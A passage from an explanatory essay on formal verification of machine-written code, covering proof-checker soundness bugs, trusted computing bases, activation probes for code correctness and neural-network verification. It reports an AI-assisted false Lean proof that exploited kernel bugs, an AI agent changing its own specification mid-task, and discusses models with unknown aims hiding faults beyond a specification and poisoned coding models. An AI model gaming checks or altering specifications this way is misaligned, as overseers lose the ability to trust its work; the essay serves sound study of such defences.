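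The other fault was in Lean's runtime and affected every version of Lean 4 released by then. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. When n was 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the program could then write far more data than it had room for. This overflow, the same mistake as in binary search, was in C++ code that lean-zip's proofs assumed to be correct. The Lean developers had a fix under review when the blogger wrote.

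The fuzzing runs are good evidence that the proofs were effective, since programs that read compressed files have a long history of memory errors. But users run the whole library, and a crash in the archive reader is just as disruptive when the compression code is correct.

### Earlier tests of verified software

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, found a similar pattern in CompCert, the verified C compiler. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. If two compiled versions print different answers, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers.

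"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports that CompCert compiled some test programs wrongly because of errors in its front end, which had no proof at the time. After CompCert's developers fixed these errors, about six years of processor time spent on testing produced no further wrong results. Every other compiler tested had errors in the middle stages of compilation, which CompCert's proof covers.

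One of the CompCert bugs was in the formal description of the processor's machine language. The compiler produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field cannot hold a number below −32,768. The description omitted this limit, so the proof held only for a processor without it. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected the instruction.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, which must keep several servers consistent even when messages are lost. Some of the bugs could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects a system to the network and the disk, three in the specifications, and two in the verification tools. For example, one system relied on the network never delivering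 a message twice, which its network protocol does not guarantee. Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the verified protocols, which are the hardest part for people to get right.

These bugs clustered where verified code meets unverified code, so testing can focus on that small area. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for it that detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Cedar: proofs about a model, tests of the code

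Amazon's Cedar is a language for rules about who may do what, such as which employees may read a document. Its developers wanted fast production code in Rust, which is hard to prove correct, so they also wrote a simpler version in a language made for proofs, first Dafny and later Lean. One theorem about the simpler version is that it refuses any request that a rule forbids, even if other rules permit it.

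The theorem is about the model, not the Rust code that customers use. To connect the two, a program generates random rules and requests, runs both versions on them and reports any difference. This is much stronger than ordinary testing because the model supplies the expected answers, so nobody has to work them out in advance, and the model has been proved to have the important properties. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) report that the proofs led them to four bugs in the component that checks rules for mistakes, and that comparing the versions and running other random tests led them to 21 more.

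Amazon can change its Rust code without redoing any proofs, but it trusts tests to reveal whether the theorems still apply. As Dijkstra observed, testing can reveal bugs but can't prove that there are none. If the Rust code and the verified version disagree on one random input in a billion, 100 million random tests have only about a 10% chance of finding the disagreement.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

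A kernel error is potentially worse than any of these faults, because it could cast doubt on every theorem checked with that kernel. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. It contained no gaps marked "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The Lean developers had a fix an hour later, according to their account, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes the corrected release, dated the same day as the report.

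The kernel lacked a check on part of an unusual kind of data type. The developers describe this omission as an error in the program, not in the logic it implements. A person writing ordinary Lean would not have run into it, because another part of Lean catches such definitions before they reach the kernel. nanoda made this check but lacked an unrelated one, and the false proof used both gaps to pass both checkers. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's error shortly before, and current versions no longer had it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

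Mathematicians were bound to look closely at a disproof of a famous conjecture. The same error could have produced an invalid proof that a payroll program was correct, which far fewer people would have examined.

That error was one of several that summer. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding another in the kernel six days earlier. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* documents a third, which was still present in a test version of 1 August but absent from several independent kernels. In September Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean's check marks next to a nonsensical proof of that theorem. The kernel's rules were sound in this case, and the fault was in a low-level function for handling text. Lean is itself a program with a runtime, so faults in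 the lower layers can affect the checking of a proof as well as the program the proof is about.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, acknowledges in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic, that people have found such errors in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, not only in Lean. Proof assistants differ partly in how much the kernel has to do. Lean's kernel processes definitions of data types directly, whereas Isabelle's usual logic builds them from simpler definitions outside the kernel, so a mistake in that construction should lead to a rejected proof.

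### How people guard against a bad proof

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends stronger checks when a proof may be malicious, meaning constructed to mislead the reader or the checker. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Such a proof can be misleading without any intent to deceive, because a search for anything the checker accepts can find a proof that passes only because of a bug in the checker.

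The simplest check is to list the axioms a theorem depends on. Lean's three standard axioms say, roughly, that two statements which imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element from any collection known not to be empty, and that one can treat related objects as equal by grouping them together. If a proof of the division program had assumed 0 = 1, the list would include that as a fourth axiom. It would also include any gap marked "sorry", even one in another file. The list also shows when a proof relied on running compiled code instead of checking the calculation in the kernel, in which case Lean's compiler must be trusted too.

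Listing the axioms does not show whether the theorem is the intended one. Lean lets authors define their own notation, so a file could make "r < y" mean something trivial while the theorem still looked right on the screen. A tool called comparator deals with this as follows:

1. A person writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file.
2. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful code should be unable to affect the rest of the computer.
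3. It exports the finished proof as plain data, which can no longer run any code.
4. Outside the sandbox, it has a kernel check the exported proof from the beginning.
5. It confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file.

This procedure would have stopped Hulin's error, but not the one behind the Collatz proof, because that error was in how the kernel itself handled the exported data. Using several kernels guards against such errors. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, people have written versions of Lean's kernel in several programming languages, and an error in one is unlikely to be in another.

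If two kernels each wrongly accept one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept about one in a million. This estimate applies only to accidental mistakes, because someone searching for a proof that exploits both kernels needs only some error in each, as the Collatz case showed. Kernels may also share errors. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because it follows that kernel's treatment of data types.

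The number of independent kernels has grown quickly. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, listed 36 checkers, including variants of the same program, written in languages such as Rust, Haskell and COBOL. Fifteen, including the official kernel and nanoda, rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the site's collection, while one accepted five. The fastest checked Mathlib in about a minute of computing time, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel. Running several good checkers therefore takes very little computing time compared with finding a proof, but having many checkers does not protect against errors if some of them are unreliable.

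The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through all of these defences. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 files passed the kernel and that the five main theorems use only the three standard axioms. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the other kernels included con-leche and con-ron, which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

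A proof that Lean's proof checker is sound protects against programming errors like the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a soundness proof that covers all of Lean's logic must assume something that logic cannot prove.

### Fetzer's objection

Even with perfect axioms and a perfect kernel, the program still has to run on a physical machine. James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof can guarantee what such a machine will do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

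1. A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises.
2. For an abstract machine, people can make the premises true by definition. They can simply stipulate that r := r − y subtracts y from r.
3. For a physical machine, the corresponding premise is that this chip subtracts correctly, and people can support that only by observation.
4. A conclusion about the physical machine therefore depends on observation too, and could turn out to be false.

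Fetzer compared this with the difference between pure and applied mathematics. For example, mixing a litre of water with a litre of alcohol gives less than two litres. This shows that adding volumes is the wrong model for mixing them, not that 1 + 1 = 2 is false. He concluded that verification could not be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance, even in theory.

The steps are sound, and people who verify systems have made the same point. Avra Cohn, who worked on the verification of a microprocessor called Viper, wrote in 1989 that logical reasoning cannot apply to a physical device or to an intention. The disagreement is about what follows from this. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will hold also relies on measured properties of steel, but the calculation is still useful because it reduces the question of whether this bridge will stand to questions about steel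 that people have tested many times.

Without a proof, confidence that the division program works for numbers nobody has tried depends on trials of that program. A proof makes that confidence depend instead on whether the chip subtracts, compares and adds correctly, which every other program on the same kind of chip also tests. The evidence still comes from experience, but there is far more of it. It helps less with rare conditions that few programs create. In 2014, researchers showed that reading the same rows of a memory chip very rapidly could change bits in neighbouring rows, even though every instruction was legitimate.

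Fetzer is therefore right that verification cannot guarantee complete reliability, but no engineering method can. His conclusion is still a reason not to call software "provably safe" without saying what the proof assumes.

### Which layers can shrink

Developers can remove the compiler from the trusted base by verifying it, as with CompCert, or by proving theorems about its output, as Google DeepMind did for Signal's encryption library. People must then trust a formal description of the processor's instructions instead. This is usually worthwhile because one description serves every program for that processor, and anyone can test it against real chips. Such testing is needed because these descriptions can be wrong, as when CompCert's omitted a 16-bit limit.

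The runtime and the operating system can shrink too, but mostly for programs designed to allow it. A small device might run a verified program directly on seL4. Most software runs on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines, and proofs about that software describe only how Linux is supposed to behave. Bun also depends on JavaScriptCore, a large JavaScript engine written in C++. Even a complete proof of Bun's new Rust code would leave that engine in the trusted base.

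Engineers can verify a chip's design, and Intel greatly expanded its use of formal methods after the Pentium error. A proof about the design would rule out a missing table entry, but not a manufacturing defect or a bit flipped by radiation. Engineers guard against those with error-correcting memory, repeated calculations and tests of the finished chips.

The kernel is already small, and independent versions and proofs about the checkers can make it more reliable. The axioms will remain, but Lean has only three alongside its basic rules, and mathematicians have long used similar principles without finding a contradiction. An error in the kernel or the axioms would be very serious, but for most programs it is a less likely cause of failure than an unchecked number in a file header. Teams that verify machine-generated code should therefore spend most of their remaining testing effort where verified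 code exchanges data with everything else.

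## Whether checking the code requires understanding the model that wrote it

The trusted base includes axioms, a kernel, a compiler and a chip, but not the program's author. If leaving out the author is right, people can rely on code from a language model without understanding the model's internal computation (its weights and activations, and the algorithms they carry out). That would be convenient, because researchers can so far explain only small parts of what large models compute.

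The argument for leaving out the author has four premises:

1. Whether a program meets a specification depends only on the program's text, the meaning of the programming language and the specification.
2. Anyone can check a proof of this without knowing how someone found it.
3. The checker is sound, and the program's author has no influence over it.
4. The specification covers everything that matters to the program's users.

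The first three premises are enough to show that the author makes no difference to the property proved. The fourth is needed only for the stronger conclusion that users can ignore the author altogether.

### Older forms of the argument

Parts of this argument go back to the late 1960s, when the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn designed Automath, one of the first languages for proofs that a computer can check. He wanted the checker to be simple enough that a sceptical reader could write another one. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. Lean and Rocq meet it, but Dafny normally doesn't, because it accepts the SMT solver's answer without keeping a proof to check.

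Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed in 1989 to check a program's results instead of the program. Their checker runs after the program. It must accept the result if the program is correct on all inputs, and very probably reject it if the result is wrong. It must also be faster than any known program for the problem, so that it can't simply solve the problem again. To check that x divided by y gives quotient q and remainder r, the checker only needs to confirm that x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y.

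Random choices can greatly reduce the computation such a check needs. Suppose a program outputs C as the product of two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers. The checker can instead pick a random list v of zeros and ones and compare A·(B·v) with C·v, which takes about three million. If C is wrong, each comparison has at least a one-half chance of revealing the error, so 50 rounds with independently chosen lists miss it less than once in 10^15 times.

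Translation validation, which Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced in 1998, applies the same idea to compilers. After each compilation, a separate tool tries to prove that the machine code does what the source code specifies. The seL4 developers used this method to extend their proof to machine code from GCC, a compiler that nobody has verified.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied it to programs from strangers. They wanted an operating system to run such programs inside its own kernel, where a fault can damage everything else on the computer. Their method, proof-carrying code, divides the work between a code producer and a code consumer:

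1. The consumer publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read a network packet but may write only to its own memory.
2. The producer sends the program's machine code together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The consumer derives a verification condition from the code it received and checks that the enclosed proof proves exactly that formula.
4. If the check succeeds, the consumer runs the program at full speed, with no safety checks along the way.

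The producer has the harder task of constructing the proof. Necula and Lee's consumer needed only 1 to 3 milliseconds to check a proof for a small program that filters network traffic. If someone alters the program in transit, the consumer derives a different condition, and the old proof will usually fail. If it still succeeds, the altered program is safe too. A digital signature gives much weaker assurance because it only identifies the sender, and even honest senders make mistakes. However, a safety policy usually covers much less than correctness. For example, a division program that always returned zeros would obey any policy about memory.

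### Tegmark's proposal

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes controlling very capable AI by not deploying the most powerful neural networks. People would instead use these networks to discover new algorithms and knowledge, then have them turn what they know into verified software from specifications that people write, a process called vericoding. The code and the proof might both be too long to read, but Tegmark argues that this doesn't matter, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the checker needs only 300 lines of Python.

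Checkers of about that size exist, for instance for Metamath, a proof language with extremely simple rules. But Tegmark supports his plan with the success rates that Bursuc and colleagues reported, and the highest of these were in Dafny, which depends on an SMT solver with hundreds of thousands of lines of code rather than on a tiny checker.

Tegmark also conjectures that more intelligent networks can express a larger share of their knowledge as code. He gives the example of someone who invents a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station and writes it down for others to verify instead of steering the rocket personally. This example suits the plan because people can state precisely where the rocket should go. A good translation of a poem is much harder to specify, and a more intelligent network would not change that.

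### Properties that depend on what someone knows

The first premise is true of the division program. Its three verification conditions involve x, y, q and r, but not who wrote the program. The same is true of any property we can state in terms of what a program does when it runs.

Some security properties are different because they concern what somebody knows. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method that uses two fixed constants to generate random-looking numbers. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that relates them. With that number and a small sample of the output, that person could predict the rest. Nobody else could feasibly work out the secret number.

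If the author chose the constants at random, nobody can predict the output, but if the author kept the secret number, the same text is unsafe, and no proof about the text alone can distinguish the two cases. NIST withdrew the method in 2014. Cryptographers often avoid the problem by deriving constants through a public procedure that leaves the author almost no choice. Anyone who lets a model choose such constants should require the same kind of procedure.

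### Evidence that depends on how someone found it

The second premise holds for proofs but not for most other evidence. In Rabin's test for prime numbers, 221 passes a round with the number 174. If a computer picked 174 at random, the pass is some evidence that 221 is prime. If someone searched for a number with which 221 would pass, the pass is no evidence. But the equation 221 = 13·17 proves that 221 is composite, no matter who found it or why.

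Tests of a program are much weaker evidence if its author could see or choose them, since a compiler, for example, could pass known tests by using hard-coded values. The random check of a matrix product has the same weakness, because a program that could predict the random vector could return a wrong matrix that passes. Users who rely on samples therefore need to know something about the program's author, unlike users who rely on a proof.

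### Thompson's compiler

The third premise requires a sound checker, and kernels have had errors. It also requires that the author could not tamper with the tools. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how hard that can be to establish. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack in three steps:

1. He changed the C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password he knew.
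2. He made a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiled its own source code, it inserted both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this version once, installed it, and removed both changes from the source.

From then on, the source code of both programs was clean, but compiling the login program still added the secret password, and recompiling the compiler produced one that would add the password again. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, Thompson really did this at his workplace. A colleague noticed because the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself.

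Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's conclusion that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. A proof about the login program's source would have been correct without revealing the password, whereas a proof about the machine code would have failed. This is one more reason to verify machine code, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did. But a proof checker is also a compiled program, so a compiler could recognise the checker's source and add an instruction to accept any file that contains a certain mark.

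David A. Wheeler later worked out a defence. To check a suspect compiler that should be the result of compiling its own clean source, a tester compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and always produces the same output from the same input, it should match this second result bit for bit. Tampering would show up as a difference, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same trick.

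Who wrote a proof checker matters more now that models write compilers and proof checkers as well as ordinary programs. Agreement among ten proof checkers written by copies of one model would be weaker evidence than agreement among ten written by different people, because the copies may make the same mistakes. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* argues that the AI and the verifier should not come from the same vendor, since that creates a conflict of interest. The largest projects of 2026 partly met this condition, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the kernels of Rocq and Lean, which neither company created.

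### Two copies of the division program

The fourth premise is the weakest. Suppose a careful engineer and a model with unknown aims each write the division program, and their files are identical to the last character. Two customers each receive one of the files with the same checked proof, and neither has read the code.

Both customers know equally well that the program returns the right quotient and remainder. But the specification doesn't mention running time. The program loops once per subtraction, so anyone who can time it can estimate the quotient. If x is part of a secret key, this leaks information about the key. The newsletter Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods? (2025) calls the failure of proofs to rule out such leaks the "world-spec gap".

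Both files have this weakness, whoever wrote them. The customers don't know that, so they have to estimate how likely it is that their file contains a fault the specification doesn't cover. It is reasonable for them to take the author into account. The following probabilities are invented to show how this works:

| What the customer has done | Chance of an uncovered fault, engineer's file | Chance of an uncovered fault, model's file |
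|---|---|---|
| Checked only the proof | 0.1% | 5% |
| Also had a reviewer look, who finds 90% of such faults but found none | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| The same, but the author hid any fault so well that the reviewer finds only 30% | not applicable | 3.6% |
| Added the missing requirements to the specification and checked a new proof | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the table hold only if the trusted base is sound. In the last row, it no longer matters who wrote the code, because the specification now states the property that customers previously had to guess about. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* gives an encryption example in which a model's code passes every test, but one of its branches depends on bits of the secret key. If the specification requires that running time not depend on the key, the proof fails and exposes the leak.

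If the two customers compare their files and find them identical, they should agree on a single probability, since either both files have a fault or neither does. The 5% expressed one customer's uncertainty about the text. The division program is only a few lines long, so both customers could read it and disregard who wrote it. Nobody can do the same with the million lines that Claude added to Bun, so the author's reputation remains part of the evidence.

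An author's aims also affect where the faults are. Suppose an honest author would make 100 mistakes, 80 of which would violate the specification. A proof that the code meets the specification would rule out those 80. An author who wants to do harm can read the specification and will put every fault in behaviour it doesn't cover, so the same proof may rule out none of them. A specification written with honest mistakes in mind may therefore be too weak for code from an author with unknown aims.

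### When one model writes everything

If one model writes the program, the specification and the proof, a successful check shows only that the program meets the model's own specification. Qian and colleagues' experiment showed how often such specifications leave out part of the requirement.

The most useful separation is between the specification and the code. Someone other than the coding model should write the specification, or at least read it, preferably before any code exists, so that the code's faults can't carry over into it. A second model can do this, but a copy of the coding model would probably misread the request in the same way.

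Using different authors for the program and the proof does not make the result more reliable, because the checker rejects an incorrect proof whoever wrote it. A model that has just written a loop is also well placed to propose its invariant. But the original specification and the final check have to be outside the model's control, since Spiwack's agent changed his specification during the work.

Deliberate interference is another reason to separate the roles. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* warns that an attacker who poisons a model's training data, or takes over the service that provides it, could put subtle weaknesses into everything the model writes. An independent specification is a defence because the attacker doesn't control it, whereas they could also weaken a specification written by the same model.

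### Predicting errors from activations

Most generated code has no formal specification, so nobody can prove it correct. Researchers have therefore tried to predict errors from the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They usually use a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations. To fit one, they record activations for many programs, run tests to find out which are correct, and choose weights that give correct programs higher scores.

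AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct program scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1.

Activations do contain such a signal. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, found it in five models with up to 13 billion weights, and their probe was up to 20% more accurate than classifiers that read only the code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift*, used two larger models and tested whether the signal survives a change of programming language among Python, C++ and Java. They compared the probe with the model's own confidence, the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether the program is correct:

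| AUROC for predicting whether a program is correct | Qwen3-Coder-30B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, trained and tested in the same language | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Probe, tested in a new language | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Model's own confidence, in a new language | 0.76 | 0.69 |

In a new language, the probe was hardly better than asking the model. The results were worse still when the methods had to compare several programs for the same task, with every method scoring between 0.58 and 0.64.

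The probes seem to detect hard tasks more than bad code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) probed a small model's activations after it processed the task but before it wrote any code. On 444 programming problems, the probe scored 0.881. Longer tasks are usually harder, but task length alone scored only 0.657, and the probe still scored 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations. Campos and colleagues likewise found that for Qwen3-Coder, a probe that used only the task did as well as one that also used the program. For gpt-oss, the task-only probe did clearly worse, 0.72 against 0.85, so that model's activations held more information about the code itself.

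Probes can still help choose among several attempts, at least on familiar kinds of task. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, found the direction in which activations differ between correct and incorrect programs and used it to rank candidates. On one benchmark, this raised the success rate by 21.3% on average, compared with 17.7% for an existing ranking tool. On another, it raised the rate by 51.1%, but choosing a candidate at random already gave 32.5%.

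In a follow-up study, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) found that this signal is fragile. They tested 576 combinations of models, data and extraction methods. The method that worked best on a benchmark of practical Python tasks picked the correct program out of four 71% to 77% of the time. When they derived the direction from a different set of tasks, which a model had written, the same method succeeded only 16% to 28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They hoped to get a cleaner signal from pairs of programs that differed only in a small planted fault, but this didn't help.

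Finding the part of the activations that controls a model's judgement of a program doesn't show whether the judgement is right. Campos and colleagues asked each model whether its own programs were correct, then looked for a small part of the activations that would transfer the answer when copied from one run into another. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying them transferred the answer more than 90% of the time, but those activations predicted whether the answer was right hardly better than chance. With Qwen3-Coder, the method did help to identify unreliable answers in a new language.

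Activations may also show where an error is. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, ranked the lines of programs already known to be wrong. In the best case, a faulty line was among the top three 81% of the time. Finding faulty lines was much harder when correct programs were mixed in.

Researchers have had less success using the signal to make models write better code. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied six models that write code by repeatedly revising a partly hidden text. Pushing the activations toward correctness did not reliably improve the code, although pushing them the other way made it worse.

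The best use of these signals is to decide which programs people should check first. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are wrong, and the team is willing to review a fifth of the correct ones. If the scores for correct and wrong programs follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.88 catches about 79 of the wrong programs, and one with 0.69 catches about 44. Either probe is useful to a team that can't review everything, but the first would leave about 21 wrong programs unreviewed and the second about 56.

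Probes still partly depend on a specification, because researchers need tests to label the programs they train on. A team without tests has to use a probe trained on other tasks, and probes perform worst under those conditions. The faults in these experiments were ordinary mistakes or small edits by researchers, so the results don't show whether a probe would detect a fault that a model had deliberately hidden. Customers of most commercial models can't use probes, because they have no access to the activations.

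### Which properties depend on the model

Checking a property of a program's behaviour does not require understanding the model that wrote the program, as long as people have stated the property formally and check it with trustworthy tools. This applies to the division program's postcondition, memory safety, and even running time if the specification mentions it.

Understanding the model that wrote the code is useful where the specification is incomplete or missing and the code is too long to read in full. A team that knows the model's typical mistakes can review the code where those mistakes are likely and add the missing requirements. The model's past record on similar tasks may be enough to identify these mistakes, and its activations can help a little.

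Answering a question about something other than the program's behaviour requires knowledge of its author. For example, whether anyone can predict the output of Dual_EC_DRBG depends on how its constants were chosen. Similarly, a proof about the division program doesn't show whether the next program from the same model will be correct. A long record of good work is evidence, but like tests, it doesn't cover new situations, in which the model may behave differently. Understanding the model's internal computation could in principle cover them.

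The argument also changes if the program calls the model while it runs. The program's behaviour then depends on the model's weights, so by the first premise the check must cover the weights too.

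## Proofs when the model is itself part of the running program

A help desk program might send each customer's email to a language model and pay the refund the model outputs. The amount it pays then depends on the model's weights as much as on the surrounding code.

Some properties of a program that calls a model can be proved without knowing anything about the model. If the surrounding code rejects every refund larger than the customer's payment, a verifier can treat the model's output as arbitrary text and still prove that no refund exceeds the payment. Other properties depend on the model's judgement, for example that it never recommends a refund when the customer's email doesn't ask for one. To check this, the surrounding code would itself have to determine what an email asks for, so the proof has to include a property of the network.

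In some ways a network with fixed weights is an easy program to verify. It performs a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and a few other functions, so it always terminates and nobody has to find a loop invariant. Verification is hard because there are so many possible inputs. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, distinguishes 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that only runs the model and looks at its outputs must, in the worst case, try every input. A practical verifier has to use the weights, or a set of inputs with enough structure to treat many at once.

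### Carrying bounds through the layers

Network verifiers work much like the interval analysis of the division loop. They start from ranges for the inputs and compute each layer's ranges from those of the previous layer.

A typical neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and outputs 0 if the sum is negative. Engineers call this last step ReLU. Here is a tiny network whose two neurons use weights from an example in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026):

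```
n₁ = 2·x₁ − x₂, or 0 if that is negative
n₂ = x₂, or 0 if that is negative
output = n₁ + n₂
```

Suppose x₁ is between 0 and 2, x₂ is between 1 and 3, and someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 4.5.

With intervals alone, 2·x₁ − x₂ is at least 2·0 − 3 = −3 and at most 2·2 − 1 = 3, so n₁ is between 0 and 3. Since n₂ is between 1 and 3, the upper bound on the output is 6, which is too high to prove the property. The bound is too high because the calculation uses x₂ = 1 for the first neuron and x₂ = 3 for the second.

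Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the inputs. If s is between −3 and 3, ReLU(s) is at most s/2 + 3/2, the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph. So n₁ is at most (2·x₁ − x₂)/2 + 3/2, and the output is at most x₁ + x₂/2 + 3/2. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, this bound is 5, which is closer to the true maximum but still too high.

The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If 2·x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, the output is 2·x₁ − x₂ + x₂ = 2·x₁, which is at most 4. If 2·x₁ − x₂ is negative, n₁ is 0 and the output is x₂, which is at most 3. In both cases the output is at most 4, so the property is true.

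Each neuron that could be on either side of 0 can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could require 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Good verifiers split cases only where it helps most, but no method can be fast on every network unless P equals NP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that shows why. Each of its 100 small networks encodes a SAT formula, so a verifier that decides the property has also solved the formula.

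### What network verifiers can handle

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition, where they had to prove properties of given networks or find counterexamples. These are some of the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Weights | Properties decided |
|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Classifiers for pictures in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
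| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Most of the image properties require the network to give the same label to a given picture if its colours change by no more than a tiny amount. Such a property covers only that picture and its near copies, so the network may still mislabel another photograph of the same object.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGGNet16 is large, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's activity fixed. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are hard to verify even when tiny. Their attention mechanism multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, like the product q·y in the division invariant, so linear bounds fit badly. The vision transformers in the competition were shallower and narrower than usual, and they labelled only about 60% of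 ordinary pictures correctly.

Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 transformer properties as true and received full marks. But the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so the benchmark was unlikely to expose a wrong answer, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Tools must support a reported violation with an input that anyone can run through the network, but they supply no proof when they report success. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, and the winner gave one. Vibecheck, which came second and gave none, is "vibe-coded", meaning that a language model wrote much of its code. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. They also note that many tools assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers.

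Language models are much larger than any of these networks, and some openly published ones have more than a trillion weights. Text also lacks a good equivalent of "nearly the same picture", because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. One could instead require that small changes in a model's internal representation of the text cause only small changes in its output. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this requirement suits language badly, because it would prevent the sharp shifts of attention that many algorithms need. Researchers have obtained guarantees for narrower questions. For instance, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies claims about where the first layers of GPT-2 direct their attention.

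### Proofs that use knowledge of the mechanism

Bound propagation uses a network's weights but no knowledge of the algorithm they carry out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing the algorithm makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The goal was to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy.

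The researchers first worked out what the models do. A model attends more to larger numbers, whatever their position, and increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The model then copies the number it attends to. Given 12, 50, 31 and 7, it directs almost all its attention to 50 and outputs 50.

A brute-force proof needs none of this because it runs the model on every input. The "cubic" proof, whose length grows with the cube of the range of numbers, uses the fact that attention averages the numbers it covers. Suppose the largest number is 50 and the last is 7. If the model is right whenever the remaining places contain only 7, 12 and 50, and whenever they contain only 7, 31 and 50, it must also be right when 12 and 31 occur together. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. It also assumes the least favourable order,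 which weakens the result only slightly because order barely affects the model's output.

Even shorter proofs replace most of the table of attention scores with the simple rule that larger numbers get more attention. They assume the worst case for whatever the rule leaves out.

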